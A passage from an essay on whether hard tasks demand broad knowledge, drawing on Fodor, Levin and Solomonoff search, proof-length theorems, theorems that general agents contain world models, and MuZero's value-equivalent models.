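Smith's point matters for measuring breadth, because a million stored sentences might barely help an agent predict how its surroundings behave. If the entry for "pen" says that pens are small but nothing in the system uses this to work out that a toy box won't fit inside one, then the system's world model is narrow, however many facts it stores. Cyc's history is consistent with this worry, though the project had plenty of other problems. Language models are some evidence against the strongest version of it, since a network that has never seen or touched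 a street can still work out from text which of two things was tired. Perhaps the abilities Smith had in mind leave enough traces in what people write for a system to recover a good part of them.

### Fodor and the reach of evidence

These predictions were all about particular tasks, but Jerry Fodor made a general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He held that perception depends largely on modules that are "informationally encapsulated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes his definition, in which the data that can bear on a perceptual hypothesis include "considerably less than the organism may know". For example, in a familiar visual illusion, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards, still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system does not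 use the measurement.

Fodor argued that deciding what to believe is different, and he modeled it on the confirmation of scientific hypotheses. He called confirmation isotropic, meaning that the relevant facts may come from anywhere in what people already know. In principle, botany constrains astronomy if somebody can think of the connection. He added that confirmation also depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity, which nobody can judge by looking at one part. He inferred that no encapsulated module could decide what to believe.

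Botany has in fact constrained astronomy. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in the rings of Japanese cedars for the years 774 and 775. The rise is evidence of a burst of radiation from space, most likely from an extreme storm on the Sun. A researcher who thought that trees had nothing to do with the Sun would have missed it. But the discovery required little botany, chiefly the fact that the trees add one ring a year.

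Isotropy means that any given fact may bear on a problem, but it doesn't follow that an agent must know many facts. The value of broad knowledge depends on how likely distant facts are to matter, which isotropy leaves open. Suppose there are 1,000 subjects outside an agent's own, and each independently has one chance in 1,000 of containing a fact that would solve its problem. An agent that knows ten of these subjects has about a 1% chance of knowing such a fact, compared with about 39% for one that knows 500 and 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) for one that knows them all. If each subject instead has one chance in a million, any subject may still matter, but even an agent that knows all 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of knowing such a fact.

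Even when a distant fact matters, an agent may not need to know it beforehand. It could look the fact up, though it would have to suspect that there was something to look for. It could also make a more direct measurement or reach the same conclusion another way. Fodor's argument is a reason not to deny an agent access to other subjects when the problem is scientific, but it doesn't establish that the agent must already know them all.

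In mathematics, someone can check a formal proof using only the proof itself, the axioms and the rules of inference, but knowledge from any area might help them find one. For example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a connection that Gerhard Frey proposed between the theorem and elliptic curves.

### Sorting the tasks in advance

A narrow method succeeded at chess because chess has complete rules, simulation that takes little compute, and an exact test of success. The same features later made Go suitable for AlphaZero, and recent small networks exploit similar ones in single kinds of puzzle. The tasks given to Dendral and METEO were not as easy to simulate, but people could list in advance nearly everything the inputs would refer to. They can't do that for general translation or the damaged milling machine, because a sentence or an accident can involve anything.

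How difficult a task is for humans predicts very little about whether it needs general knowledge. The hardest task on the list for most people is beating Kasparov at chess, and the easiest is understanding where John's toy box was. How much information a task leaves out is a somewhat better predictor. The sentence "The box was in the pen" doesn't give the sizes of the objects, so a translator has to know them already or find them elsewhere. Translators need broad knowledge because the missing information can be of so many kinds, even though each gap may be trivial to fill.

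Almost any plausible rule would fit so few cases, so it matters whether anyone proposed these criteria before seeing the results. There is some evidence that Lenat and Feigenbaum did. Ten years before Kasparov lost, they wrote that a few special tasks have a fixed target, such as beating all humans at chess, and that a large enough increase in speed could solve these without their principles. They contrasted this with cancer research, where a million people working at once would not find a cure in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its result determines what to try next. That is most of the distinction between quick and slow feedback. They did, however, know that fast chess machines were already reaching master level, an advantage Hofstadter did not have in 1979.

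Still, these predictions were uneven. The same list of special tasks includes understanding spoken words in real time, but engineers solved that mostly by training on huge amounts of recorded speech and text, so speed alone was not enough. The criteria correctly marked Go as a task for narrow methods because it has closed rules and exact scoring, but they did not show which method would work or when. In 1997, just after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took less than twenty.

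The criteria are least helpful for problems that meet some of them but not others. Proving a formal theorem, like playing chess, has a closed set of rules and an exact test of success, but it provides little feedback along the way. A drug trial eventually produces a result for each candidate, but no set of rules covers everything a human body might do with the drug.

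## How prior knowledge shortens a hard search

When a problem has an exact test of success, such as opening the inherited safe, knowledge only saves time. According to the theory of search, each bit of relevant information roughly halves the work.

### Searching through programs

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that works on every problem of this kind. It tries programs instead of answers, because a short program can often produce a long answer. A program that is l bits long gets 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

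Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of learning from data, describes a way to search for a program that produces a correct answer in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. The searcher picks a small time limit T, runs each program of l bits for at most T/2ˡ, and checks the outputs. If none passes, the searcher doubles T and starts again. Suppose a program of l bits produces a correct answer in time t, including the check. The search will find it once T reaches 2ˡ × t. Each round takes at most T, and the time limits of all the earlier rounds add up to less than that of the last one, so the whole search takes about 2ˡ × t, up to a small constant factor.

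The searcher doesn't have to know which program works or how long it will run. For any problem, the method is slower than the best program by a factor that depends only on that program's length, not on the size of the particular case. But this factor can be astronomically large, as Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. A program of 1,000 bits, about as long as one line of text, gives a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

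Prior knowledge shortens the program that the search has to find. If the searcher already has a routine for solving quadratic equations, a new program can call it by a short name instead of spelling it out. With knowledge K, the program length l is replaced by m, the length of the shortest suitable program that may call on K, and the search time falls from 2ˡ × t to 2ᵐ × t. At one microsecond per trial, a 60-bit program takes about 36,500 years to find and a 35-bit program about 9.5 hours. Achille and Soatto note that mathematicians shorten their own searches in the same way when they give a recurring argument a name, such as "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality". The name makes the argument quicker to write and more likely to come to mind.

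Achille and Soatto's central theorem is that the logarithm of the speed-up from past data equals the information that the data share with the solution. This follows almost directly from their definitions, so it is more a way of measuring knowledge than a discovery about the world. The measure is in bits, regardless of subject, so ten bits of good advice make a search about 1,024 times faster whether the advice is a lemma from the same field or a fact from an unrelated one.

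Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), a paper from the mid-1980s that appeared online much later, compares the searcher to a gambler. If many bets offer the same prize at different odds and prices, the gambler should start with those that give the highest chance of winning per dollar. Levin's method does this with computing time in place of dollars. Solomonoff proved that if all the searcher's knowledge is in the odds, and it can learn how long a candidate takes only by trying it, then no other method is more than twice as fast. A cleverer general search method can therefore add very little, and almost all further improvement has to come from better odds. This result is close to a formal version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle, and like that principle it doesn't require the knowledge to be broad.

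### What it costs to find a useful fact

The search takes 9.5 hours only if the searcher already knows which piece of knowledge to use. If it has no idea which of N items it needs, specifying the right one takes log₂ N bits, or about 20 for a library of a million. Each of those bits doubles the search time, just as each bit of the program does. A fact that shortens the program from 60 bits to 35 then reduces the total only to 55, and the search takes about 1,140 years. In a library of 1,000 items, the pointer takes about 10 bits and the search a little over a year. A distant fact is worth having only if it saves more bits than it takes to find. A solution that needs three unrelated facts from the large library takes about 60 bits for the pointers alone, as many as the whole program takes without prior knowledge.

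Broad knowledge can even slow down ordinary work. Suppose that number theory fills 1,000 of the million items and that a solution uses 20 familiar lemmas from it. A searcher that expects 99% of useful facts to come from number theory will take only about 22% longer to find this solution than one that knows only number theory, but it needs about 27 bits to specify a fact from outside the field. A searcher that expects only half of useful facts to come from number theory needs 21 bits for an outside fact. But it needs one more bit for each lemma than the searcher that knows only number theory, so it takes about a million times longer to find all 20. Which of the two broader searchers does better depends on how often distant facts matter, which Fodor's argument left open.

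Clues in the problem make relevant facts easier to find. If something in the problem statement narrows a million items down to 100, specifying the right one takes fewer than 7 bits instead of about 20. Solomonoff wanted his system to learn when to apply each useful routine, which is a way of learning such clues. A good researcher's advantage over an encyclopaedia is probably mostly the ability to recognize these clues.

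### Whether harder problems gain more

Achille and Soatto also come close to a formal argument that difficulty makes knowledge more valuable. They assume a world with infinitely many fixed facts, a few of which come up constantly and most hardly ever. A text that refers to facts n times then covers about nᵝ different facts, where β is between 0 and 1. For natural language β is about 0.8, so a text ten times as long covers roughly six times as many facts. If solutions come from the same source as the training data, training can save up to about Tᵝ bits on a solution T steps long. Training therefore helps most with long solutions, and a searcher could have found the short ones by brute force anyway.

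This supports part of the claim that hard tasks need broad knowledge, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumption that longer texts, including solutions, always draw on more facts. The model also doesn't assign facts to subjects, so all of them could be about prime numbers.

They also prove that learning can never save more bits than it takes to describe the process that generates the problems. This limit uses a measure of information that ignores computing time, so it leaves out anything a reasoner could in principle work out from the rules. Training could therefore improve AlphaZero enormously even though the rules of Go fit on a page, because what it learned already followed from those rules. Knowledge can be very useful even when it contains nothing new, because it spares the agent from working something out again.

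### Learning easier problems first

Ray Solomonoff measured how hard a problem is for a particular machine as t/p, where p is the probability the machine assigns to a solution its trainer knows and t is the time needed to test that solution. According to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, he named this the "conceptual jump size" by analogy with human problem solving. It is an upper limit, because the machine may find a faster solution than the trainer's. It also changes as the machine learns. In Ray Solomonoff's example, t is a microsecond and p is 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes more than 300 years. If experience halves the number of bits the machine needs to describe the solution, p rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds.

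Solomonoff's training sequence is a curriculum in which each problem is a small step beyond those before it. Suppose that a 60-bit solution consists of three 20-bit parts, and that each part solves an easier problem with its own test. At a microsecond per trial, searching for all 60 bits at once would take about 36,500 years, but the machine can find each part in about a second. If it keeps the parts in a library of eight routines, there are only 512 possible sequences of three to try. The whole search then takes about three seconds, provided that joining the parts takes no further instructions. Without the separate tests, the machine would still have to find all 60 bits at once.

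This formal argument strongly supports learning easier problems first, but it doesn't support taking those problems from other subjects. Solomonoff worked mainly on a sequence of problems in elementary algebra, from evaluating expressions to solving simple equations to symbolic integration. He planned to teach the machine to understand English sentences about algebra next, but left out word problems because they usually require knowledge of the outside world. Experiments are needed to find out whether easier problems from other subjects ever help more.

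One of Solomonoff's ways to design a training sequence is to take a hard problem with a known solution, break the solution into simpler functions, and set a problem for each. This doesn't work for a problem that nobody has solved. As Grace Solomonoff points out in her notes, a trainer can use such a sequence to teach only what the trainer already knows. A machine could instead run short searches on all the data it can find and build on any regularities it discovers, but this would be very slow. So the method is weakest for original research, where the claim that hard tasks require broad knowledge matters most.

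Faster computers can partly replace a good training sequence. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff says that faster computers had made training sequences much easier to write, because the machine could manage larger jumps. Each doubling of speed makes up for one missing bit of information. A machine a million times faster makes up for about 20 bits, the number needed to pick one item from a library of a million without guidance.

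Solomonoff also considered merging machines that had learned from different sequences. The simple way is to average their probabilities, but then no new function combines a part from one machine with a part from another. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that ten experts in one room are good, but ten "in the same head" are far better. Drexler's collections of focused services have the same problem if a solution needs parts from several services, unless one service can call on all of them.

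### Measuring difficulty by the hints an expert needs

Nobody knows how to write down a mathematician's knowledge as a set of program lengths, but the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a measure of a proof's difficulty that takes this knowledge as given. He described it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses to an AI model's solution of a famous problem in geometry. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers's informal measure, which came out of discussions in his research group, is "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It defines the difficulty of a proof as the length, in bits, of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it.

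An expert can always replace a k-bit hint by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers suggests a formula like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hints. Levin's formula multiplies the two quantities, on the assumption that the searcher must work on each hint for a while to find out whether it helps. If k is 10 and t is 40 hours, adding gives 1,064 hours at one hour per hint, while multiplying gives about 41,000. Gowers acknowledges that his formula ignores the time needed to explore the tree of possible hints, and says one could adjust for that.

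To give hints a length in bits, Gowers imagines a book that translates short codes into generic advice, with the most useful advice getting the shortest codes. The code 0 might mean "look for a counterexample" and 1 "look for a proof". But a short hint can still be very surprising, as when it points to an idea from a remote area of mathematics or one that seems as if it shouldn't work. Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the unit distance conjecture, so the one-bit hint to look for a counterexample would have given him much more than one bit of information. A mathematician who gave the conjecture a 2% chance of being false would gain about 5.6 bits from learning that it was. Gowers thinks the measure could allow for this, though he hasn't worked out how.

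The measure depends on what the experts already know, because an idea they have read about needs no hint, or at most a generic one to look it up. We could therefore measure how much breadth helps with a particular proof by comparing the hints needed by a specialist with those needed by someone who also knows the field that the key idea came from. If the difference is only a few bits, the specialist could make up for it by searching longer.

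Gowers guessed that the AI's proof would need a fairly short series of hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, on how many different distances there must be between points in a set, would need quite a bit more. Their solution used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He called this wild speculation, and it is hard to judge how surprising a proof was after seeing it. Still, his guess links a proof's difficulty to its use of ideas that seem unrelated to the question, though all of these ideas are mathematical.

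He later gave a reason why such hints are hard to learn from the literature, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Published proofs leave out the dead ends and the reasons for abandoning them. A system that learns from these proofs gets plenty of the knowledge in solutions but very little of the knowledge people used to find them.

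### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

Knowledge can also make the proof itself shorter. Some statements have only enormous proofs from one set of axioms but a short proof from the same axioms plus one more. Take the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers and a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. If such a proof existed, the statement would be false, and checking the proof would disprove the statement within Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent, so adding the axiom that it is consistent allows a proof of a few lines. Without that axiom, the statement can still be proved by checking that no shorter string is a proof, but this takes at least a googolplex symbols.

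Kurt Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936 for a ladder of systems. The first system deals with numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. As Buss states the result in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, for any computable function f, there is a theorem whose shortest proof takes more than f(s) steps in one system but only s steps one level up. Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians later proved versions that count symbols, or that count steps in restricted languages. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps in the ordinary language with addition and multiplication.

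Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that adding one suitable axiom can shorten some proofs by more than any computable bound. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (2014) gives the exact statement. Let T be a set of axioms, let α be another statement, and let W_T(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from T. If no program can decide which statements follow from T together with "not α", then no computable function f satisfies W_T(φ) ≤ f(W_{T+α}(φ)) for every theorem φ of T.

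Suppose such an f existed, and we wanted to know whether a statement ψ follows from T and "not α". This is equivalent to whether T proves "α or ψ". With α as an axiom, "α or ψ" has a short proof of known length, because it follows directly from α. If T also proves "α or ψ", f would give a maximum length for its shortest proof from T. A program could then check every proof up to that length and determine whether ψ follows, which contradicts the assumption that no program can.

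Daoud and Pakhomov (2025) note in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* that adding any axiom a theory can't already prove has this effect, provided the theory has a computable list of axioms and includes a few basic facts about addition and multiplication. But the theorem guarantees only that some proofs become dramatically shorter, and those in the argument above are proofs of contrived statements of the form "α or ψ". It doesn't imply that the proof of anything someone cares about becomes shorter.

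The axiom α must also be new, meaning that it doesn't already follow from T. If it does, anyone can insert its proof once and then use it freely, so adding it as an axiom saves at most the length of that proof. Most distant lemmas that mathematicians borrow already follow from axioms that everyone in the field accepts. Borrowing a lemma with a 1,000-step proof saves a proof checker 1,000 steps, but a searcher without the lemma might never find those steps. The lemma therefore helps mainly with the search, which the speed-up theorems don't measure.

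Proofs can even become shorter without any new content. Daoud and Pakhomov compare two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers under addition only. One set includes the principle of induction, and the other instead has a separate axiom about remainders for each prime number. Both prove the same theorems, but for a certain series of statements about division, the proofs without induction are doubly exponentially longer. An agent may gain as much from organising what it knows about one subject as from learning about another.

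### Removing the outside tools afterwards

Outside tools can also turn out to be unnecessary after someone has used them to solve a problem. The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/ln x, and that the percentage error shrinks towards zero as x grows. The theorem is about whole numbers, and around 1850 Pafnuty Chebyshev got fairly close to it by elementary means, showing that for large x the number of primes is between about 0.92 and 1.11 times x/ln x. But the first full proofs, by Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin in 1896, relied on complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers.

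Many mathematicians suspected that the prime number theorem could not be proved without complex analysis. In 1921 G. H. Hardy said that an elementary proof, meaning one that avoids complex analysis, seemed extraordinarily unlikely, and that finding one would mean rewriting the theory. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948, and the theory did not need rewriting. Most readers find the elementary proof harder to follow than the older ones.

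Selberg and Erdős's elementary proof of the prime number theorem shows that proving it does not require complex analysis. Complex analysis may still have helped the search, since it led to a proof about half a century earlier. Selberg and Erdős also knew that the theorem was true, so they had no reason to spend time looking for a counterexample. But we can't say how long number theorists would have taken without complex analysis, because we have no such history to compare. The same caution would apply if someone found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that avoids elliptic curves.

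### When computing or testing is the obstacle

The base-2 logarithm of the time Levin's search takes is roughly l + log₂ t, where l is the length in bits of the program it finds and t is that program's running time. Learning which program to run reduces only l. If people already know what to compute and the computation is just long, more facts from other subjects usually don't help.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so they used logical rules to discard huge groups of colourings at once. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a 200-terabyte proof. They needed a lot of skill in designing this kind of search, but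 no knowledge beyond mathematics and computing.

A random 60-bit key is a more extreme case, because nothing in an encyclopaedia makes it easier to describe, so the search still takes up to 2⁶⁰ trials. Achille and Soatto consider a function that is easy to compute but that nobody can reverse except by trying every input. Guessing the first k bits of an n-bit input leaves only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possibilities, but the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so guessing doesn't shorten the search on average. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. A new mathematical idea can turn a long computation into a short one, but that idea would itself be knowledge, most likely about the function.

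Achille and Soatto also warn that systems with enough computing power could become "savants", which find answers by brute force without learning any method they can reuse. A correct answer to a checkable problem therefore doesn't by itself show how much the system understood.

All these results assume that the agent can test a candidate whenever it likes. Achille and Soatto restrict their theory to this case and say that most real problems also involve learning from data what counts as success. In drug development, the test is an experiment. Suppose a chemist has narrowed the choice to 1,024 compounds and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time could take 85 years, and five more bits of knowledge would cut that to 32 months. If each test took a microsecond, the same five bits would save less than a thousandth of a second. Slow tests make knowledge far more valuable, but the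 formula gives no reason to expect those five bits to come from outside chemistry.

The formula also omits what an agent needs in order to have a test. In Levin's search, the test is always available and requires no resources, so a theorem about that search cannot show whether an agent must understand people and institutions to get its experiments done.

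## What theorems about agents say a hard goal requires

Levin's search tests candidate answers, but many agents have to act, and each action changes their situation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent of this kind, and watch what it does, can work out how its environment behaves. The agent's choices must therefore already contain that information. They conclude that an agent cannot learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model.

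The theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, so it doesn't prove that hard tasks require broad knowledge. However, its proof gives a fairly clear idea of what happens when an agent has only one goal.

### The theorem

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

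The simplest goals require the agent to reach a given state, either at once or eventually. A goal can also require several such steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to fail and how hard engineers are to find.

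The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal of depth up to n. The observer can then estimate any P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

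For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.075 when n = 101, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.425 and 0.575. When n = 10,001, the maximum error is about 0.0075, so making the goals about a hundred times deeper reduces it tenfold. The estimate can be accurate even when the agent often fails, provided the goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at a depth of 10,001 its choices would still determine P to within about 0.022.

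The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.0047, so an agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible, or as nearly six times as likely as it is.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the agent. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet either by pressing a red button and then seeing the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then seeing it open more than k times. Each push counts as two steps, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for getting the specified result. Pressing the button adds one step, so the goal has a depth of 101.

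Pressing a button commits the agent, so it should choose whichever alternative is more likely. If k is 0, the door will almost certainly open more than k times, so the agent should press blue. If k is 50, red is certain to succeed. The observer raises k from 0 to 50 and notes where the agent switches from blue to red. A perfect agent switches at 15, the median number of openings, and 15/50 gives the right answer of 0.3.

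An imperfect agent can choose the wrong button only when the two alternatives are about equally likely. With a failure rate of 10%, it would still have to switch at exactly 15, and with a failure rate of 50%, it would have to switch somewhere from 14 to 16. The general formula is looser because it has to hold for every probability, depth and failure rate.

This works even if the agent has no map and makes no plans. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, and haven't shown how the agent uses it. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

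A second theorem shows that depth is essential. It applies to agents that are perfect at goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Such an agent only has to rank its actions. If it pushes the left door instead of the right one, the left door must be at least as likely to open, but the chances could be 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%. Its choices therefore don't narrow down any single probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

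*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) connects this with the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But for a one-step task, a good controller may take the same action every time, in which case calling it a model means very little.

### Depth makes knowledge accurate, and variety makes it broad

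Real tasks are hard in several ways at once, and depth corresponds to one of them, the long chain of actions. In the proof, greater depth means more pushes on the same door. The extra pushes let the observer estimate one probability more accurately, but they give no information about the door in the next room. To learn about that door, the observer has to set a new series of goals that mention it, and the theorem assumes the agent will be good at those too.

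According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the observer needs only some of the possible goals, and the number needed grows in proportion to n × A × S², where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At about 50 goals per combination, the observer needs about 100,000 goals. Each goal is simple, but together they refer to every part of the environment, so the theorem derives broad knowledge from competence at a wide range of goals.

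The agent has to find its way back to the door after each push, but it can do so without knowing everything in between, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent can achieve these goals as reliably as any other by moving at random after its first action, since it will reach the door eventually. It only has to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that his result might fail if there were a penalty for slowness.

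If the agent has only one goal, with k fixed at 15, that goal is still 101 steps deep. But an observer can learn from the first action only whether the door opens more or less than about 30% of the time. A single goal with many decisions could reveal more, though only about things that affect those decisions. The theorem therefore does not cover a single fixed goal, however hard it is.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see everything, provided the failure rate is below one half. In the second case, the agent's choices reveal how the environment behaves even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals refer to the real states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may know nothing about the world behind its observations.

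The theorem supports part of the claim that hard tasks need broad knowledge. If success depends on a long series of chance events, an agent cannot reliably do well without knowing roughly how likely they are. Richens and colleagues also point out that a set of simple tasks may be enough to force an agent to learn everything it needs, in principle, for any other task in the same environment. This is a plausible explanation of how general-purpose models acquire broad knowledge as a by-product of varied training. But the breadth comes from the variety of the tasks, since none of them has to be hard.

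The theorem adds almost nothing for formal proofs. Every legal move in a proof language has only one possible result, so each P is either 0 or 1, and a program that encodes the rules already has a perfect world model in the theorem's sense. The program may still never find the proof, because the search may take too much computation, and the theorem covers only information.

### Competence that varies from place to place

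It is hard for any real agent to stay within a single failure rate on all goals, because small errors accumulate. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at each step is about 10% less likely to complete 10 steps and 63% less likely to complete 100. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result for agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is less than perfect, for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows.

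This weakens Richens and colleagues' remark that sufficiently deep goals would reveal an arbitrarily accurate model, because the failure rate would have to stay constant as the goals got deeper. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which sets a maximum depth.

In practice, an agent may not need to be competent at every goal for a fairly accurate world model to be recovered from it. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The world models they recovered were still fairly accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth, as in the theorem.

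Lu and colleagues replace the guarantee for the whole environment with separate guarantees for individual transitions (combinations of state, action and next state). For each transition, they build a set of goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If an agent passes a test based on these goals, its choices must reflect that probability accurately, even if it is wrong about other transitions. These guarantees can also be much tighter. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the maximum error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from Richens and colleagues' formula.

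The test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so people can use it to audit an agent in an environment they already understand, but not to discover unknown facts. Lu and colleagues also prove that this requirement is hard to avoid, because when an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

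A demonstration of the approach used a maze with 625 positions and an agent that had learned from limited experience, so its model had many errors. When a key and a door were at places where the agent had passed the test, it collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal path. When a pen and some paper were at places where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The agent could therefore do a task of many steps reliably even though its model was wrong about much of the maze.

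*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a similar experiment that holds the total amount of error roughly constant. An agent in a small grid had to pick up a key and go through a door. It succeeded 97% of the time when the errors in its model concerned irrelevant features, but never picked up the key when they concerned relevant ones. An agent's average accuracy about the world may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it can reach a particular goal.

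### A maze with one exit

A smaller maze shows why a single goal lets an agent ignore so much. Suppose a visitor enters through a gap in the outer wall and wants to leave by the only exit, another gap in the same wall. The left corridor leads there in 10 steps. A visitor who knows this route can be completely wrong about the rest of the maze and still get out. A visitor in no hurry does not even need to know a route, because keeping one hand on the outer wall eventually leads to the exit. Neural networks can likewise perform well with an incoherent map.

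Now suppose the visitor wants to leave quickly. The left corridor takes 10 steps, and a middle corridor takes 6 if a door halfway along is unlocked. If the door is locked, the visitor has to walk the 3 steps back and take the left corridor, for a total of 16 steps. If p is the chance that the door is unlocked, the middle corridor takes 6p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 10p steps on average, which is less than 10 when p is more than 0.6. To compare the two routes, the visitor has to know something about the door, which didn't matter before. If there were a third route through a cellar that sometimes floods, the visitor would have to know something about the cellar too.

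Grimm, Barreto and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "take the left corridor". The value of a state under a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from that state on. In the maze, the agent might lose one point for each step. An agent can evaluate a policy by repeatedly adding the reward for the next step to the expected value of the state it leads to. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of possible value functions, if this calculation gives the same results with both, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

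If "take the left corridor" is the only policy in the set, a value-equivalent model of the maze can assign any probability to the door being unlocked. If the set also includes "take the middle corridor", the model must assign the correct probability. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or value functions never increases the number of acceptable models, and that only the true model remains once the sets include every policy and every value function. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes 1,900 independent numbers to describe. Five policies that together try every action in every state leave at most 1,000 of these numbers undetermined when combined with ten independent value functions, and none when combined with twenty.

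Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) show in *Proper Value Equivalence* that a capable agent with a single goal need not know everything about its environment. They required a model to reproduce only the value functions that policies actually have under one fixed system of rewards. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every possible policy, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy. If the colour of the walls has no effect on how long any route takes, the visitor can compare all the routes in the maze without knowing the colour. It would matter if the visitor were asked to find the blue room. Richens and colleagues' theorem depends on being able to change the goal in this way.

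### The price of ignoring the rest

DeepMind's MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, shows that a model of this limited kind can be enough for very hard tasks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero looks ahead using a learned model instead of built-in rules. The model predicts only the immediate reward, the next move to play and the eventual outcome, and nothing in its training requires its internal state to correspond to the position on the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Grimm and colleagues (2020) interpret MuZero's training as a form of value equivalence.

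But a model that is accurate only for familiar policies can mislead an agent that tries something new. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero on two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout. It found that MuZero's model evaluated policies less accurately the more they differed from those that had produced its training data, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by favouring moves to which its existing policy gives high probability, where the model is more accurate.

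This is a more serious argument for breadth than anything in Richens and colleagues' theorem, because hard problems often call for an approach that nobody has tried, and an agent that has learned only what its usual methods depend on will judge an unusual one poorly. But MuZero lacked knowledge of unfamiliar situations in the same game, and more varied practice at that game might well supply it.

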